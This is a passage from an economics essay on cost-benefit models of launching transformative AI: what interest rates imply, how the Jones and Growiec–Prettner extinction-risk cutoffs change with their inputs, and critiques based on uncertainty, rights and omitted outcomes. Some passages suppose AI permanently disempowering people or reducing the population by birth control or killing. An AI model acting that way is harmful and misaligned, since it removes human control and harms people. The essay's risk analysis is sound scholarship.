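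Low rates are also weak evidence against moderate fears. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worthless if humanity is extinct by then, or if everyone is so rich that another dollar makes no difference. If investors see a probability q of either outcome, the yearly yield should rise by about −log(1 − q)/30. A 50% probability would add 2.3 percentage points, but a 10% probability would add only 0.35 points. American ten-year real rates rose by more than two points in 2022, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Interest rates can therefore rule out an investor consensus that extinction or limitless wealth is likely, but we can't use them to tell a 10% chance from none.

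Some economists doubt that faster growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that growth can take different forms. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may remain valuable to the rich, so they will keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this exception. They also accept that uncertainty can lower rates, because people save more when they fear AI will leave them poorer.

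Two papers by the same economist predict opposite effects of AI on interest rates, which shows how little the theory settles. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when AI arrives will control more of it. Competition for that wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In Maresca's second paper, as Blockworks describes it, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to almost zero. This can happen if the gains go to owners of risky assets while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less.

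Interest rates have tended to fall after AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner.

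The result is only suggestive. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, moves this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time on one test and 8% on another. In a 30-day window, the figures are 13% and 15%. The simplest explanation is that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless wealth, by about 0.1 percentage points. This is hard to believe, because thirty releases would have lowered that estimate by 3 points, which is possible only if it was very high to begin with or other news kept raising it between releases.

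Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations for the falling yields and say their data can't settle which is right. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, dispute that the fall means investors expect less growth. They think AI growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields instead rise around the release of models that anyone can download.

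Even if economists could read interest rates perfectly, the planner would still need to know why rates had risen. In the formula above, growth and danger both raise the rate, so a rise of five points could mean that investors expect much faster growth or that they expect to die. Share prices don't settle the question either, because faster growth would raise future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them.

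### How the advice changes when one input moves

This table uses published results. In each row, one input changes and the others stay fixed. The percentages in the two advice columns are the highest acceptable risk of extinction at launch.

| Input that changes | From | To | Advice before | Advice after | Model and other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard rate | 1% | 2% | Use AI for 40 years | Don't use AI | Jones, log utility |
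| Curvature (γ) | 1 | 2 | Use AI for 40 years | Use AI for 4.5 years | Jones, 1% hazard rate |
| Growth with AI | 10% | Infinite consumption | 4.9% | 7.1% | Jones, γ = 2 |
| Growth with AI | 5% | 40% | 8.7% | 53% | Growiec and Prettner, log utility |
| Growth with AI | 5% | 40% | 0.11% | 0.30% | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 |
| Death rate after launch | 1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 29.0% | Jones, γ = 2 |
| Discount rate | 0.2% | 5% | 88% | 34% | Growiec and Prettner, log utility |
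| Discount rate | 0.2% | 5% | 0.08% | 0.28% | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 |
| Yearly fall in launch risk | 1% | 10% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Bostrom, starting risk of 50% |

The table leaves out Growiec and Prettner's results for a change in γ because changing γ in their model also changes another input, the value of a year of life. They write that a more patient planner accepts more risk of immediate extinction. Their figures show this for log utility, but at their preferred γ of 1.5, a more patient planner accepts less risk.

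The sharpest change is in the first row, where doubling the hazard rate reduces the years of AI from 40 to zero. Jones regards both rates as well within the range of uncertainty. The decline is steep but continuous, since the same formula gives 20 years of AI at a hazard rate of 1.25% and about seven years at 1.5%.

A planner who can't tell whether the annual risk of extinction from AI is 1% or 2% should lean towards caution. Using AI for 40 years when the true rate is 2% lowers expected welfare by a quarter, while refusing AI when the true rate is 1% gives up only about a tenth of the available welfare. If the two rates are equally likely, the best choice is about seven and a half years of AI, which raises expected welfare by just 0.6% and carries an 11% risk of extinction. A slight change in almost any other input would erase that gain, so in this case the model's results are no real reason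 to use AI at all.

### Made-up probabilities

Climate economists have already argued about whether numbers like these are useful. Their models link the economy to the climate and estimate the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does. In "Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?" (2013), Robert Pindyck called these models "close to useless" for choosing policies. He argued that modellers could pick the discount rate more or less as they liked, and that the equations that turned warming into lost output had no real basis in theory or data. The models also gave no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. He later added that they give a false impression of knowledge and precision.

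All of this could apply to models of AI. Pindyck still suggested working from rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Jones's launch model is close to this. It has only a few inputs and produces a cutoff for the probability of extinction, rather than taking that probability as an input. Readers can compare the cutoff with their own estimate.

The criticism is stronger against models with many guessed inputs. In Gan's model of an agreement between countries and Bostrom's model of when to launch, uncertainty about the inputs can reverse the advice. For Jones's cutoffs with γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, that uncertainty mostly widens the range, and the cutoff stays in single figures whether AI brings 3% growth or infinite wealth.

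### Missing options and outcomes

Jones's planner can only adopt AI or reject it. Suppose γ is 2 and a powerful AI would bring 10% growth with a 4% risk of extinction. The risk is below the 4.9% cutoff, so the planner adopts the AI. Now suppose engineers could build a more limited system that brought 5% growth with a 1% risk. On Jones's scale, where the world without AI scores 325, the powerful AI scores 328 and the limited one 332. The powerful AI would score higher than the limited one only if its risk were below 2.7%.

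When a model compares AI only with no AI, its cutoff is the most risk a planner should accept, and any option better than no AI lowers that cutoff. Jones concedes this for delay and safety research. He says that society may do best to wait while it can still reduce the risk, and that calculations like his apply once no further reduction is possible.

The models also leave out most outcomes between great prosperity and extinction. For example, people could survive but permanently lose control of their future to machines. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, a launch with a 3% risk of extinction passes Jones's test. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose control and live half as well as they would have without AI, the launch fails the test. If life under the machines were as bad as life today is good, a 2.5% chance of it would rule out the launch even with no risk of extinction.

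Treating all catastrophes as extinction sometimes makes AI look too dangerous. Many models rely on a survey question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Jones's model uses the whole reported probability as the risk of extinction. With γ = 2, launching AI at a 5% risk of extinction narrowly fails his test. It would pass if half of that 5% were instead the risk of a loss of control that left people half as well off.

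An AI that cared about people could still leave many of them worse off, because it would have to decide what counts as a good outcome for everyone. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI that maximised total welfare might fill the world with people whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, by birth control or by killing. These cases are speculative, but they could determine whether launching the AI is worthwhile, and a model with only two outcomes can't represent them.

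### Irreversible loss and rights

Another criticism is that expected utility is the wrong tool for evaluating a gamble that could end in extinction. Averaging seems sensible for bets that people can repeat, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out, but people can't repeat a bet after it has led to extinction.

The usual case for expected utility, however, rests on conditions for consistent choice, not on repeated bets. One condition is that if people prefer one outcome to another, they should still prefer it when it comes with a small enough chance of something terrible. People reject this condition if no amount of wealth would make them accept any added risk of extinction, however small.

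People who refuse to accept any added risk of extinction in exchange for economic growth would still need to estimate the risk with and without AI. They would have to choose whichever option had the lowest total risk of extinction, even if the difference were one in a trillion and the cost were most of the world's income. They would also have to support a dangerous AI launch if it removed more risk from other sources than it added.

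A related worry is that a society that accepts a 5% risk for one technology will accept it for each one that follows, until catastrophe strikes. After 20 such gambles, the chance of survival would be only 36%. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would not keep accepting the same risk, because each success leaves less to gain from the next gamble. If the technologies arrive in quick succession and offer only more consumption, the planner will never accept a total risk above 7.1%, the most it would accept for infinite wealth. With log utility there is no such limit, which is a good reason not to base these decisions on it.

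People may also care more about humanity's survival than the standard formula allows. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this would amount to a higher discount rate, and that their range of rates already covers it. That can't be right for an immediate risk. Caring more about survival should lower the risk the planner accepts, but in their results with γ = 1.5, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% raises the acceptable risk at launch from 0.22% to 0.28%.

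Some critics reject the whole method because it treats people's lives as something a planner may gamble with. On this view, people have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death by others, and large benefits to other people don't override it. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, and by the same reasoning a company would not be allowed to launch an AI system that might kill everyone.

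It is hard to say how large a risk must be before it violates someone's rights. Every driver and every power station exposes strangers to some small risk of death, and a right against all such risks would forbid many ordinary activities. Robert Nozick, a strong defender of rights, struggled with this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A defender of rights therefore needs some threshold, and the expected benefits will probably influence where it lies.

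The rights objection still has force when the risk is large. No government lets a company expose bystanders to a 5% chance of death, even if the bystanders would also gain. A planner's calculation might show that people would be wise to accept the gamble, but that doesn't give anyone else permission to take it for them. The objection therefore changes the conclusion about who may launch, but not the cutoffs. People who die of diseases that AI could have cured have a weaker complaint of this kind, since in most moral views failing to save someone is less serious than killing them.

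### Why use models at all?

Jones says his simple models are meant to "elucidate the economic forces" involved, not to give an exact answer. They do that quite well. Few people would have guessed that infinite wealth might be worth only a 7% risk, or that caring more about the distant future could make a planner more willing to take risks if AI also lengthened lives.

The mathematics was needed to show how much the answer depends on γ, and that halving the death rate has a much larger effect than tripling growth. But critics often complain that it only restates opinions that could have been put in words, and this is partly true. Anyone who assumes that extra wealth soon stops mattering will naturally conclude that people shouldn't risk much for it.

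People who refuse to use a model still make the same assumptions without stating them. Someone who would accept a 10% risk of extinction purely for 10% growth must think γ is about 1.5 or lower, if they accept the rest of Jones's setup. Someone who would reject a 1% risk even if AI halved the death rate must think extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, doubt that the cures will come, or object to the gamble on moral grounds. They may be right, but writing the assumption down lets others challenge it.

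The defence of these models holds only if their results are reported with their assumptions. Jones's best-known figure, a one-in-three chance of extinction, depends on log utility, a hazard rate of 1% and no economic growth without AI.
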